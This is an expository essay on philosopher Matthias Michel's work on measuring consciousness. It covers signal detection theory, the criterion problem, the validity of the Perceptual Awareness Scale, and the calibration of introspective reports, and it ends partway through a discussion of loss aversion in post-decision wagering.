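# Matthias Michel on measuring consciousness: the Perceptual Awareness Scale, calibration, and the step to animals and AI

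## Collecting reports of awareness and separating sensitivity from response bias

Matthias Michel is a philosopher of science who joined MIT's philosophy department in fall 2024. According to the department, most of his recent work concerns the methods and foundations of the scientific study of consciousness. In much of that work, he asks how researchers can know that a measure of consciousness measures consciousness.

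Consciousness researchers have to sort perception into conscious and unconscious. A person perceives a stimulus consciously when there is something it is like for her to perceive it. She perceives it unconsciously when she picks it up well enough to act on it, but it feels to her just like perceiving nothing. To develop theories of what makes the difference, researchers need clear cases of both, but only the subject has direct access to her experience. Michel (2017) explains in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science* that everyone else has to rely on the subject to detect by introspection whether she had an experience and to report it adequately, and on the experimenter to draw the right conclusion from the report. An error at any of these steps can look like a discovery about consciousness.

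### A masked-stimulus trial

In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen, and about 50 milliseconds later a second pattern (the mask) appears close to the same place. At that delay, subjects tend to see the shape on some trials and miss it on others, although the display is the same each time. After each display, the subject does two tasks, and she may repeat this a thousand times. The Type-1 task is about the stimulus, such as whether it was a square or a diamond. The Type-2 task is about her own perception or her own answer, such as whether she saw the shape or how confident she is that she identified it correctly. Laboratories collect Type-2 responses with "seen" and "not seen" buttons, confidence ratings, or graded scales such as the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale.

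Suppose she names the shape correctly well above chance on trials she marks "not seen". She may seem to have perceived it unconsciously. Blindsight is a much more dramatic version of the same pattern. Patients with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing stimuli in part of their visual field, yet when forced to choose, they locate or identify those stimuli far better than chance.

But a button press reflects the subject's decision about how to respond as well as what he experienced. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel gives the example of a subject who earns $100 every time he answers "guess". The subject will keep answering "guess" even though his perception has not changed.

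### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard framework for separating sensitivity from response bias. Even when the screen is blank, the visual channel that would respond to a target has some activity, and its level varies from moment to moment. A target adds to that activity. The activity levels therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for noise alone and another, further to the right, for noise plus signal. A middling level could have come from either, so the observer needs a cutoff above which she answers "yes, it was there".

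Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. If the curves are normal and equally wide, both numbers follow from the rate of hits ("yes" when the target was there) and the rate of false alarms ("yes" when it was not):

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

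c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 31% about −0.5, and 16% about −1.

An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d' of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a c of 0, which means she has no bias toward reporting or denying a target. A second observer, with 50% hits and 16% false alarms, also has a d' of 0 + 1 = 1, but his c is 0.5. He distinguishes targets from blanks as well as she does, but he requires more evidence before reporting a target, so he denies seeing 50% of the targets while she denies seeing 31%.

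If the buttons instead read "seen" and "not seen", the second observer may press "not seen" because he had no experience of the target, or because he had a faint one that fell short of his strict criterion. This is the criterion problem, and it has troubled research on unconscious perception since the late 1950s. An experimenter who counts all of this observer's "not seen" trials as unconscious perception may be including many weak conscious perceptions. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that much of the supposed evidence for unconscious perception can be explained this way, and the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has suggested that it may be sensible to give up subjective measures altogether.

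One could answer that people should be believed unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. In *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, Michel concedes that there are two such reasons, and that both apply to the weak stimuli this research depends on.

Experiments usually mix stimuli of different strengths, and people seem to be poor at keeping a separate criterion for each. They settle on one cutoff, or on several that drift towards each other, and a cutoff that suits middling stimuli is too strict for faint ones. The numbers above show how this happens. For a stimulus with a d' of 2, the neutral cutoff lies one standard deviation above the average noise. Keep that cutoff when a stimulus with a d' of 1 comes along, and the result is 50% hits and 16% false alarms: the cautious observer of the example, produced by nothing more than a failure to adjust. (The evidence is not unanimous. Michel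 notes a 2018 study by Rachel Denison and colleagues that points the other way.)

The other reason is that people tend to adopt, often without noticing, the Neyman-Pearson objective of holding false alarms down to a fixed level, because they dislike reporting things that were not there. If the tolerated level is 16%, the cutoff has to stay one standard deviation above the noise mean however faint the target becomes. The criterion c therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 as d' falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and at a d' of 0.5 the observer denies seeing more than two thirds of the targets. Michel believes in unconscious perception, but he writes that his first thought is "conservative criterion!" when an unconscious effect looks too good to be true.

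### Two remedies for a strict criterion

Michel's first remedy is a statistical analysis of the Type-2 answers that is unaffected by a preference for answering "not seen" or "guess", just as d' is unaffected by a preference for answering "square". The experimenter counts a confident answer on a correct trial as a Type-2 hit and a confident answer on an incorrect trial as a Type-2 false alarm. With a graded scale, the experimenter can count only the top rating as "confident", then the top two, and so on, and plot the resulting pairs of hit and false-alarm rates as a curve. The area under that curve, AUROC2, is 0.5 when the ratings carry no information about which answers were right, and it rises as they carry more. A change in the observer's criterion moves them along the curve without changing the area.

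Inferring consciousness from metacognitive sensitivity requires a further premise, that introspective reports draw overwhelmingly on conscious information. If so, a subject whose ratings track her accuracy was probably conscious of the information she used. A subject who performs well but cannot tell when she is right probably was not, and reluctance to report awareness can no longer explain the mismatch. The method doesn't work for a subject who presses "guess" on every trial, because her ratings leave no curve to draw, whatever she saw. AUROC2 also rises with d', so comparing easy and hard conditions requires a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which takes Type-1 performance into account. And if some experiences never reach introspection, as the philosopher Ned Block holds, correcting for bias will not find them. Michel compares them to objects too light to move a weighing scale, which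 is a different problem from a scale that always reads low.

The second remedy is to change the task to a two-interval forced choice. The subject gets two presentations and says which was more visible, or which of her two answers she would rather bet on. Because she never has to say "seen" or "not seen", a reluctance to say "seen" favours neither presentation.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli*, built the best-known experiment of this kind. Nine observers judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right. The patch lasted at most 40 milliseconds, with three masks before it and three after. Each trial had two intervals, and the observers judged the tilt in both and bet on one of the two judgements. Without their knowledge, one interval had no patch. If perception of the tilt were unconscious,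 a correct judgement would feel no different from a guess made when there was no patch, and the observers would bet equally often on each interval even where their tilt judgements were well above chance.

As soon as observers could tell the tilt above chance, they also bet above chance on the interval with the patch. When they were 75% correct about the tilt, they bet on that interval about 69% of the time. The gap need not reflect a shortfall in awareness, since a simulated ideal observer with full access to its own evidence showed the same gap, because a bet compares two noisy intervals and a tilt judgement involves only one. The results were the same when three of the observers repeated the task with feedback and knowing about the blank interval, and in a control study that asked which interval was more visible. Peters and Lau had also informally surveyed researchers and found that 94%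 believed in subliminal processing, while 64% thought that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

Michel, in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, accepts that the design removes the bias but rejects the conclusion. To bet correctly, an observer only has to notice *something* in one interval, perhaps a greyish blob, and could still perceive its tilt unconsciously. The experiment shows that people who can tell the tilt are aware of something, but leaves open whether they are aware of the tilt.

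Later experiments closed that gap by putting a stimulus in both intervals and the relevant feature in only one. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, used pairs of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset in one interval and none in the other. When the lines appeared unmasked for about one millisecond, participants judged the direction of the offset correctly 55% of the time and picked the interval containing it 47% of the time, no better than chance. This pattern is a weak sign of unconscious perception. But participants' direction judgements tended to be more accurate when they had picked the right interval, which suggests some awareness, and the team did not claim conclusive evidence. At this duration, participants also picked the correct interval 58% of the time when the offset came first and 36% when it came second,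 so they were biased towards the first interval. Because the order was randomised, this bias cannot create a false appearance of awareness, but it can lower accuracy towards chance, and the case for unconscious perception depends on participants picking the interval at chance.

Forced choice also produced what Michel regards as perhaps the most successful demonstration so far, in a study of blindsight. Sceptics say that blindsight patients have degraded experiences and are reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory makes this testable because it predicts that, in ordinary vision, d' in a two-interval task should be √2 (about 1.4) times d' in the matching yes/no task. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey ran both tasks with a blindsight patient known as G.Y. Control subjects' results fit the prediction. G.Y.'s forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no answers predicted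 even after the √2 correction, so a strict criterion alone does not account for his denials. Phillips still disputes the case.

### When the criterion shift is perceptual

The analysis so far treats c as a fact about how people answer that doesn't affect their experience. Researchers therefore often infer that if a manipulation changes c but not d', it changed people's answers and not their perception. Michel thinks this inference is wrong, and he calls the resulting difficulty the new criterion problem.

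His example, adapted from Jessica Witt and colleagues, uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails on the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. A subject sees lines of 5 cm and 7 cm and calls a line "long" when it looks longer than 6 cm. If her impressions scatter around the true length with a standard deviation of 1 cm, she calls 84% of the long lines long, and 16% of the short ones. If she becomes more inclined to answer "short" and moves her cutoff to 6.5 cm, the figures drop to 69% and 7%. The figures are also 69% and 7% if her cutoff stays at 6 cm but inward-pointing tails make every line look half a centimetre shorter. In both cases d' stays at 2 and c moves by 0.5, but the lines look different to her only in the second.

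No general formula separates the two cases, so Michel looks for experiments in which they have different consequences. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, used confidence ratings to tell them apart. Their subjects judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and then reported high or low confidence. In one experiment, 15 people first stared at drifting dots, which makes later motion appear to go the opposite way. The point at which they were equally likely to answer "left" or "right" differed by about 23 percentage points of coherent motion between the two adapting directions. The point at which they felt least sure differed by about 20, which was statistically the same. In another experiment, the preliminary dots moved at random and an instruction told people which answer to give when in doubt. Their decisions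 shifted by roughly 13 to 15 percentage points, about as much as an illusion might have shifted them, but the point at which they felt least sure moved by half a percentage point or less, because the instruction had changed their answers without changing how the motion looked.

Still photographs of moving things can bias later judgements of direction, and the group next applied the method to the open question of whether they change perception or only decisions. In *The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence*, Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2021) found that the photographs shifted people's decisions about direction but not their confidence, which suggests that perception was unchanged.

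A response bias is the likely cause when a subject's decisions shift but her confidence does not. Michel points out that when both shift, the ratings don't show whether her perception changed or she altered her strategy for both answers. Gallagher and colleagues add that a bias people pick up spontaneously might behave differently from one they adopt on instruction, and that the link between doubt and decision could be weaker for other kinds of response, such as judging whether the dots are moving at all.

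When certain slow brain rhythms are weak just before a stimulus, a sign that neurons are more excitable, people say "yes" more often without becoming more accurate. In 2018, Luca Iemi and Niko Busch tested whether people in this state perceive more or are only more willing to say "yes". Extra excitability in the sensory channels should help someone decide which of two intervals contained a grating, but not which of two gratings tilted left, since it would boost the signals for left and right alike. A mere inclination to choose the interval with greater excitability would affect both tasks. Excitability affected only the first, which favours a change in perception. Michel admits that two successes do not guarantee a third, but he claims that sufficiently inventive researchers can solve the problem case by case, and that this is reason to keep working with reports.

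### Validity and accuracy

Michel distinguishes inaccurate measures from invalid ones. In his example, a thermometer that always reads 14°C too high is inaccurate, but it still measures temperature, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. Using the same thermometer to measure the GDP of Malawi is invalid, because the procedure does not measure the intended property at all, and it makes no sense to ask how far off the reading is. A strict criterion for "seen" resembles the 14°C error. But subtracting a bias assumes that subjects were rating their experience. If they were rating something else, such as how sharp or long-lasting the stimulus was, removing the bias would only make their ratings a more accurate measure of that other property.

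## Checking what the Perceptual Awareness Scale measures

Michel first raised the question of validity about the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS). Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard invented the scale in the late 1990s and published it in 2004. It has since become one of the most widely used measures of consciousness, but Michel argues that nobody has shown it measures consciousness.

### How subjects built the scale

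Ramsøy and Overgaard worried that an experimenter who writes the response categories cannot know how subjects will understand them. A subject who noticed a flicker but has no idea what it was may press "seen" or "not seen", depending on how she reads the words. Ramsøy and Overgaard therefore let the subjects write the categories. Five people looked at briefly flashed, masked geometric figures and rated how clearly they had experienced each figure's shape, colour and position. The experimenters suggested end points, roughly "nothing at all" and "completely clear", but said that either two steps or a hundred would be fine. All five participants finished with four steps, though Overgaard and Sandberg (2021) recall in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale* that some began with six and then found that they didn't understand where one ended and the next began.

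The original descriptions of the four steps, reprinted in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, come to this:

1. No experience: the subject has no impression of the stimulus, and any answer is a mere guess.
2. Brief glimpse: she feels that something appeared, but cannot specify it any further.
3. Almost clear experience: some aspects are more vivid than others, and she is almost certain of her answer.
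4. Clear experience: nothing about the stimulus is ambiguous, and she has no doubt about her answer.

The boundary between "no experience" and "brief glimpse" matters most for research on unconscious perception. Overgaard and Sandberg find that newcomers tend to call a perception unconscious if they have no idea what they saw, even when they felt that something was there. A two-button scale records those trials as "not seen", so subjects seem to perceive a great deal unconsciously. In the 2004 study, people who chose "no experience" were at chance in identifying the figures, while the same task with a two-way scale suggested massive unconscious influence. The PAS responds to the criterion problem by giving subjects with a faint experience a category that fits it, in words chosen by other subjects. Overgaard and Sandberg hope for a "1:1 relationship" between reports and inner states. They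 recommend at least 40 practice trials in which the experimenter asks subjects to explain the categories in their own words.

*Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the scale resists a shift of criterion. In the experiment, 26 people watched a rapid stream of line textures, in which a square appeared for 30 milliseconds on three quarters of the trials. In one type of session, subjects heard an unpleasant tone and lost one cent whenever they answered "no experience" after a square had appeared. In the other, they received the same penalty for any higher rating when no square had appeared. Although the instructions told subjects to rate what they experienced regardless of the feedback, every step of the scale shifted. Their criterion c moved from −0.59 in the first type of session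 to 0.60 in the second, while d' changed much less, from 1.29 to 1.59.

The shift also affected the brain data. Researchers usually sort recordings by the subject's rating and compare the "seen" trials with the "unseen" ones. A stricter criterion moves the weakest "seen" trials into the "unseen" group, where they are stronger than most of the others. The average signal therefore rises in both groups. When the team sorted the trials by rating, a classifier told squares from blanks better under the strict criterion, mainly in the three "seen" categories. The advantage disappeared when they left the trials unsorted.

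Sandberg and Overgaard reply in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* that they never claimed the PAS was immune to criterion shifts. They object that punishment would distort almost any psychological test, and that one instruction, to press 0 or 3 only when "100% convinced", invited subjects to report confidence instead of experience. The complaint about wording is weakened somewhat because three of the 2004 descriptions already mention guessing, certainty or doubt. The complaint about punishment is stronger, because the experiment doesn't show how far the criterion drifts in ordinary use. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues answer in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* that changing the proportion of trials with a target produces similar shifts without punishment. Both sides now agree that the PAS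 does not eliminate the criterion problem, but they disagree about how serious that is.

Fahrenfort and colleagues call this a threat to validity. In Michel's terms it is a threat to accuracy, because a shifted criterion distorts ratings that may still measure consciousness. His own objection would apply even if every subject kept a steady criterion.

### From a rating to a measurement

In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (2019), Michel describes two steps in producing a PAS result. First, the subject introspects and gives a rating, which is only an indication, like the height of the mercury in a glass tube. The researcher then interprets this indication as showing how conscious the subject was of the stimulus, and only this interpretation turns it into a measurement outcome. Critics of introspection mostly attack the first step. Michel thinks they concede too much, because they assume that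 a careful and honest rating would be a rating of consciousness.

The researcher needs to justify her interpretation, and thermometry faced the same difficulty. To read a temperature off a column of mercury, one needs to know how the volume of mercury changes with temperature. Finding that out requires measuring the mercury's temperature, which already requires a thermometer. Good measurement procedures and good theories each depend on the other, and this is called the problem of coordination.

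Michel proposes checking what the PAS measures by looking for systematic correlations. A thermometer's readings should vary with temperature but not with the colour of the object. Likewise, the PAS is valid only if its ratings vary with consciousness and do not also vary systematically with something independent of it.

Michel argues that ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale probably reflect properties of what people perceive, not of their consciousness of it. He takes his first premise from the scale's defenders. Fazekas and Overgaard hold that the clarity people report depends on how intensely and precisely they experience a content, meaning whatever the perception conveys, such as a red square on the left. Michel adds that intensity and precision may be properties of the content and not of the subject's consciousness of it. Ascribing the properties of what we experience to the experience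 itself is an error that the philosopher U. T. Place called the "phenomenological fallacy". For example, the experience of seeing green wallpaper is not itself green. In the same way, Michel says, a perceived shape can be vague or precise without the consciousness of it being either.

If that is right, a subject who gives an "almost clear" rating may have been only partly conscious of the square, or fully conscious of a slightly blurred square. Asking her to be more careful would not help distinguish the two, because her rating correctly describes how things looked to her in either case.

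Michel does not deny that a person can be more or less conscious of something, or that such levels contribute to the ratings. His argument requires only that ratings also depend on how clear the perceptual system makes the content, which could vary whether or not the content becomes conscious. The argument therefore shows that the scale's validity is unproven, although Michel sometimes writes as if it showed that the scale is invalid.

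Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether there are levels of consciousness at all. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) lists some that found an all-or-none transition to awareness and others that found intermediate degrees. If the transition is all-or-none, the differences between "brief glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear" cannot be differences in how conscious the subject is. The fact that subjects use all four steps of the PAS doesn't settle the matter, because it can be interpreted in two ways.

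### Agreement with task performance

A defender of the PAS might point to its agreement with other measures. Biologists trust the electron microscope partly because it shows many of the same structures as the light microscope, and the best explanation is that both detect something real. PAS ratings agree with performance in a similar way. When people are at chance in telling stimuli apart, they mostly choose the lowest rating, and as they improve they choose higher ones.

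Michel replies that agreement between the two procedures supports validity only if the best explanation is that both measure consciousness. He sees a simpler explanation, which is that people identify a bright, sharp figure more easily than a dim, blurred one and also give it a higher rating. The quality of the content would then produce the correlation by itself, regardless of how conscious people were of the figure. To rule this out, we would need a reason to think that people perform better *because* they are more conscious of the stimulus.

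### Two brain signals

The choice between the two readings affects what researchers can conclude from brain recordings. Researchers have proposed two main electrical signatures of conscious vision. The visual awareness negativity (VAN) appears over the back of the head and peaks about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus. The P3 is a positive wave that peaks at about 300 milliseconds, and Michel places it in frontal areas. An early signature would favour theories that locate consciousness in perceptual processing, while a late one would favour theories that require the rest of the brain to take up the result of that processing.

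Most studies that use the PAS support the VAN. Michel's main example is a 2016 study by Andersen and colleagues, including Sandberg and Overgaard. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG) and tried to predict each PAS rating from the recordings. Signals from the occipital lobe in the VAN's time range predicted the ratings, but prefrontal signals in the P3's time range did not. The team concluded that occipital activity was the more likely correlate of consciousness.

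That follows if the ratings measure how conscious the subjects were. If they measure the clarity of the content, the same data also fit a different sequence, in which the visual system first builds a clear or unclear content, producing the VAN, and the content then becomes conscious, producing the P3. Andersen and colleagues would then have found a correlate of clarity. Michel doesn't claim that this sequence is correct, only that their data don't rule it out. The dispute between early and late correlates was still open in 2025, when Fahrenfort and colleagues noted that studies differ considerably in their conclusions about the timing and location of the correlates.

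### Replies to Michel

Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues object in *No validity without a theory* (2021) that one can assess a measure's validity only relative to a theory of what it should measure. According to the theory behind the PAS, degrees of awareness consist in the quality of a perceptual content, so a scale that tracks this quality measures what it should. They argue that Michel is really attacking the theory, and that he should say which rival theory he is relying on. They also object that "levels of consciousness" usually refers to global states such as wakefulness and coma, so it is hard to tell what he thinks the PAS fails to measure.

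The complaint about terminology is fair, although Michel often specifies that he means levels of consciousness *of a content*. Skóra and colleagues are wrong to say he assumes that consciousness of a content has no degrees, since he explicitly leaves that open. Their main point also creates a problem for defenders of the PAS. If the scale is valid only for people who accept a certain theory of awareness, then Andersen and colleagues' result cannot count against a competing theory, although the result was supposed to help decide between theories.

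Overgaard and Sandberg argue that Michel's distinction requires some version of higher-order theory, on which a perception is conscious when the mind also represents itself as having it. They think there can be strong awareness of a weak percept only if such a theory is true. In their example, someone sees a person far away. She has no doubt that someone is there, but the face is a blur. They describe this without a separate quantity of awareness, saying that the position, the outline and perhaps the colours of the clothes are clear and stable, and the facial features are missing.

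This describes the case well, but it doesn't show that the distinction depends on higher-order theory. Skóra and colleagues find a similar assumption in global neuronal workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Overgaard and Sandberg accept that below the threshold of awareness, a representation can vary in strength while the subject remains unaware of it. The remaining dispute is whether strength can also vary independently of awareness above the threshold, and PAS ratings cannot resolve this.

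Their objection to the P3 is more damaging. In a 2005 experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues, subjects rated visibility on a 21-point scale, and the P3 was absent at ratings of 10 or lower. If a content becomes conscious only with the P3, subjects were conscious of nothing on those trials. Yet they gave different ratings within that range, and an earlier brain signal varied with the ratings. It is hard to see how they could have been reporting the clarity of contents they were not conscious of. A small P3 may have gone undetected, but someone would have to show that. The objection counts against the particular sequence Michel proposed, in which contents become conscious with the P3, but it does not resolve the ambiguity of the ratings.

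Overgaard and Sandberg add that accepting the criticism would mean discarding a huge number of studies, including studies by supporters of every major theory, and that Michel offers no better measure. Subjects would have to ignore how clear a stimulus looks and report how strongly they are aware of it, which few people would know how to do. Overgaard and Sandberg are right that the 2019 paper proposes no replacement, but the consequences of giving up a measure are not evidence that it is valid. By their own account, their strongest argument for the PAS is that participants say it captures how they experience clarity, and Michel can accept that.

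### Conscious of what?

Michel's 2022 paper on unconscious perception answers neither reply, but it raises another difficulty at the boundary between "no experience" and "brief glimpse". Here the subject reports whether she experienced anything at all, so the question is what she was conscious of, rather than whether clarity amounts to a level of consciousness.

Researchers commit what Michel calls the "criterion content fallacy" when they take evidence that a subject was conscious of *something* to show that she was conscious of the feature her task required. He finds this mistake in the interpretation of Peters and Lau's betting experiment, and he thinks the PAS makes it routine. By definition, a subject who reports a "brief glimpse" cannot say what she saw, yet most researchers count such trials as conscious. If she identifies the shape correctly, they conclude that she perceived it consciously,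 although she may have been conscious of a flash and perceived the shape unconsciously.

Michel cites two studies in which people often reported a weak experience even though they discriminated the stimuli no better than chance. A glimpse therefore need not involve any perception of the relevant feature, conscious or unconscious.

Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content*, had made the same point using an experiment by Perrig and Eckstein. People looked for 750 milliseconds at words joined to their own mirror image, which look like rows of odd symbols. The words influenced how people later completed word fragments, even when they had noticed only strange shapes. Such a subject could truthfully give the highest PAS rating because she saw the shapes clearly, even though she did not consciously see a word.

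Dienes and Seth were responding to *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010), the study that did most to recommend the PAS over its competitors. Thirty-six people identified a masked circle, square, diamond or triangle, shown for 16 to 192 milliseconds. Twelve then rated their experience on the PAS, twelve rated their confidence, and twelve placed imaginary bets on their answers. With four shapes, chance is 25% correct. When people gave the lowest rating, all three groups generally beat chance, but the PAS group was less accurate than the other two. Sandberg and colleagues inferred that the PAS was the most exhaustive scale, meaning it missed the least conscious perception. On their reading, some people who answered "not confident at all" had seen a little of the shape, and the PAS would have picked that up.

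The criterion content fallacy suggests another explanation. Suppose that on some trials a subject sees a flash and perceives the shape unconsciously. With the PAS she answers "brief glimpse", so the trial is not in the lowest category. Nothing she saw tells her which shape it was, so with the confidence scale she answers "not confident at all", and the trial raises the accuracy in the lowest category. Suppose, using invented figures, that the PAS group is correct on 27% of its lowest-rated trials. If a third of the confidence group's lowest-rated trials are of this kind, with 54% correct, and the rest are 27% correct, the group's accuracy across all its lowest-rated trials is 36%.

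So the lower accuracy for the PAS may mean that it detects faint conscious perception of shapes that confidence ratings miss, or that it counts unconscious perception of shapes as conscious. Both explanations predict the difference in accuracy, so that difference cannot show which is right. Asking subjects about the relevant feature would partly solve this problem. The five people who built the scale rated shape, colour and position separately. According to *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026), this precaution matters because a single rating captures only the general visibility of the stimulus. With separate ratings, subjects in Sandberg and colleagues' experiment would have rated how clearly they saw the shape, and seeing a flash but no shape would have belonged in the lowest category.

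## Calibrating reports and choosing between visibility and confidence ratings

When two report scales disagree, as the PAS and confidence ratings did in Sandberg and colleagues' experiment, researchers need a way to find out which one is inaccurate. Calibration means evaluating how reliable a procedure is and correcting it where necessary. Some philosophers argue that nobody can calibrate reports of experience. Michel answers two of their arguments in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2021).

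### Two arguments against calibration

The usual way to check an instrument is to compare it with a different instrument that measures the same property, as biologists do with light and electron microscopes. Michel calls this concordance-calibration. Elizabeth Irvine argues that it can't be done for consciousness, because researchers treat introspection as the only valid way to find out what someone experiences. Many researchers reject performance on the Type-1 task as a sign of consciousness, because blindsight patients perform well on stimuli they deny seeing. That leaves nothing to compare reports with, which makes it arbitrary to prefer one kind of report to another.

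Researchers can also check an instrument by studying how it works, a method called model-calibration. They model how a procedure would behave if it were accurate and how it would behave with a suspected source of error, then see which model fits the data. Physicists calibrated caesium clocks this way, by working out how atomic collisions and magnetic fields disturb them. But if introspection is "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", as Eric Schwitzgebel describes it, it is too tangled to model. Irvine adds that memory, association and other influences on a report probably vary with the task and the person.

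### Calibrating against an unreliable standard

Michel replies to Irvine that the standard of comparison doesn't have to be accurate. His example is the thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer. Scientists first checked thermoscopes against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew these sensations often mislead, but had no reason to think them wrong in most ordinary situations. Thermoscopes gained some credibility by agreeing with sensations in those situations.

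The scientists then needed cases in which the sensations had to be wrong. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The water can't be both, so the sensations have failed, while a thermoscope gives one reading. The scientists could therefore establish, without an accurate thermometer, that thermoscopes did as well as sensations where people could trust sensations, and better where they couldn't.

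In consciousness research, d' plays the role of the sensations. Michel starts from the principle that the better someone sees something, the more likely she is to be conscious of it. Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds at a time, and a subject presses a button whenever she sees it. Her d' is a good indication of whether she was conscious of the pictures, and a much better one than how often she blinked. If a report procedure tracks d' in cases like this, that gives us some reason to trust the procedure too.

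Irvine replies that if researchers trust reports only when they match performance, they might as well use performance alone. Michel answers with another principle, that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Blindsight patients say they see nothing in the blind field, so d' is probably misleading there. A report procedure is better than d' alone if it agrees with d' in ordinary cases and also fits what people can tell about themselves in cases like blindsight.

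Michel doesn't claim that this work is finished. Early steps include a 2014 study in which Manuel Rausch and Michael Zehetleitner compared a continuous rating scale with a four-step one and found no sign that the type of scale influenced the reports. Thermometry also required long comparisons between mercury, alcohol and air thermometers, and even between kinds of glass.

This seems to conflict with Michel's refusal in 2019 to count agreement between PAS ratings and performance as evidence of validity. Part of the conflict disappears because his question changed. In 2019 he asked whether ratings measure how conscious a subject is, but in 2021 he asks whether they detect that she is conscious at all, which he says is all that most experiments need. If clarity drives both ratings and performance, this undermines ratings as a measure of levels of consciousness, but much less as a test for its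 presence, because people who see a sharp square and people who see a blurred one are probably all conscious of it.

This is a bigger problem near the threshold, where people may perceive a stimulus well enough to answer correctly without being conscious of it. The argument there depends almost entirely on the principle that people can tell whether they are conscious of the stimulus. Michel lists exactly what these procedures detect as a question for future research.

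### Mckilliam's objection

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees that researchers can detect introspective errors but thinks Michel hasn't shown how. In the water example, the sensations from the two hands conflict, so we know that something is wrong before we consult the thermoscope. But blindsight patients consistently deny seeing the stimuli, and the question is whether we should reject their denials because of their performance.

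Michel accepts the denial because people can usually tell what they are conscious of. But his other principle, that better seeing goes with awareness, supports the opposite conclusion. Mckilliam borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Pollock. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no other evidence, you should suspend judgement, because siding with either would be arbitrary. Mckilliam adds that in disputed cases, researchers are likely to choose according to the theory of consciousness they already favour.

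He also raises what he calls the primacy worry. Arguably, we believe that good performance goes with awareness only because each of us has noticed the connection in our own case. If our reason for treating performance as a sign of awareness comes from introspection, it is unclear how performance could correct introspection.

Mckilliam's alternative is the natural-kind method, in which researchers look for a real regularity in nature behind the reports. They start by treating reports as a fallible guide, then look for behaviour and brain processes that vary with the reports so systematically that a common mechanism is the best explanation. When a report conflicts with the other evidence, they ask which account of the mechanism best explains all the data. Evidence that originally depended on introspection can therefore overrule a particular introspective report without contradiction.

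He illustrates this with mental imagery. Some people say they have no visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia. When most people imagine a green grid and then look at a green grid with one eye and a red one with the other, they are more likely to see the green one first. People with aphantasia show almost no effect. Their skin conductance also rises less than other people's when they read frightening stories, but about as much when they look at frightening pictures, and their pupils don't respond to the brightness of things they are asked to imagine. If someone claims to have imagery but shows none of the usual effects of imagery, and the experimenters can find no fault in the tests, she is probably mistaken about her own experience.

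The reverse case is harder. People who deny having imagery but show all three effects may be wrong, or they may have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam points out that people with unconscious imagery would form a third group, which researchers can look for because its members should differ from the other two groups in their cognition or their brains.

Mckilliam doesn't work through blindsight, which has the same structure as this case. Researchers can use his method to decide what further evidence to look for, but they could still disagree about which explanation is best. One reason to doubt G.Y.'s denials of awareness is that he may be using a strict criterion, but existing evidence from his forced-choice results counts against this. Siding with him is therefore less arbitrary than siding with one of Pollock's friends.

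### Modelling the errors that matter

Michel replies to Schwitzgebel that researchers don't have to model everything that affects introspection. Subjects sometimes press the wrong button, but these slips are random and largely cancel out over hundreds of trials. Some biases stay constant in one person but differ between people, and these tend to cancel out across a group, much as averaging measurements from many slightly faulty rulers gives a result close to a table's true length. But researchers who rely on these averages can't say whether a subject was conscious of the stimulus on any single trial.

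Averaging doesn't remove an error that most subjects share, such as the tendency to become more cautious as stimuli get weaker. Researchers have to model such errors. Michel's example comes from post-decision wagering, in which a subject bets on her answer instead of rating her confidence. The chance to win money gives her a reason to respond carefully, and she can hardly misunderstand what a high or low bet means. But people often dislike losing money more than they like winning it, which may make them bet low even when they have some idea of what they saw.

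A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could mislead. A subject can stake £1 or £5 on her answer, and losing a pound matters twice as much to her as winning one. If p is her chance of being right, the extra £4 is worth staking only if 4p is greater than 8(1 − p), so p must be above about 67%. If her chance is 60%, she bets low, and an experimenter who treats low bets as a sign of unawareness counts her as unaware. Someone with the same experience who weighed gains and losses equally would have bet high.

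Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested whether this happens. Thirteen people judged whether a masked string of letters was a word and then bet on their answer. The low bet was 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. In their model, the size of the high bet makes no difference if people weigh gains and losses equally, but if losses weigh more, people should choose the high bet less often as it grows.

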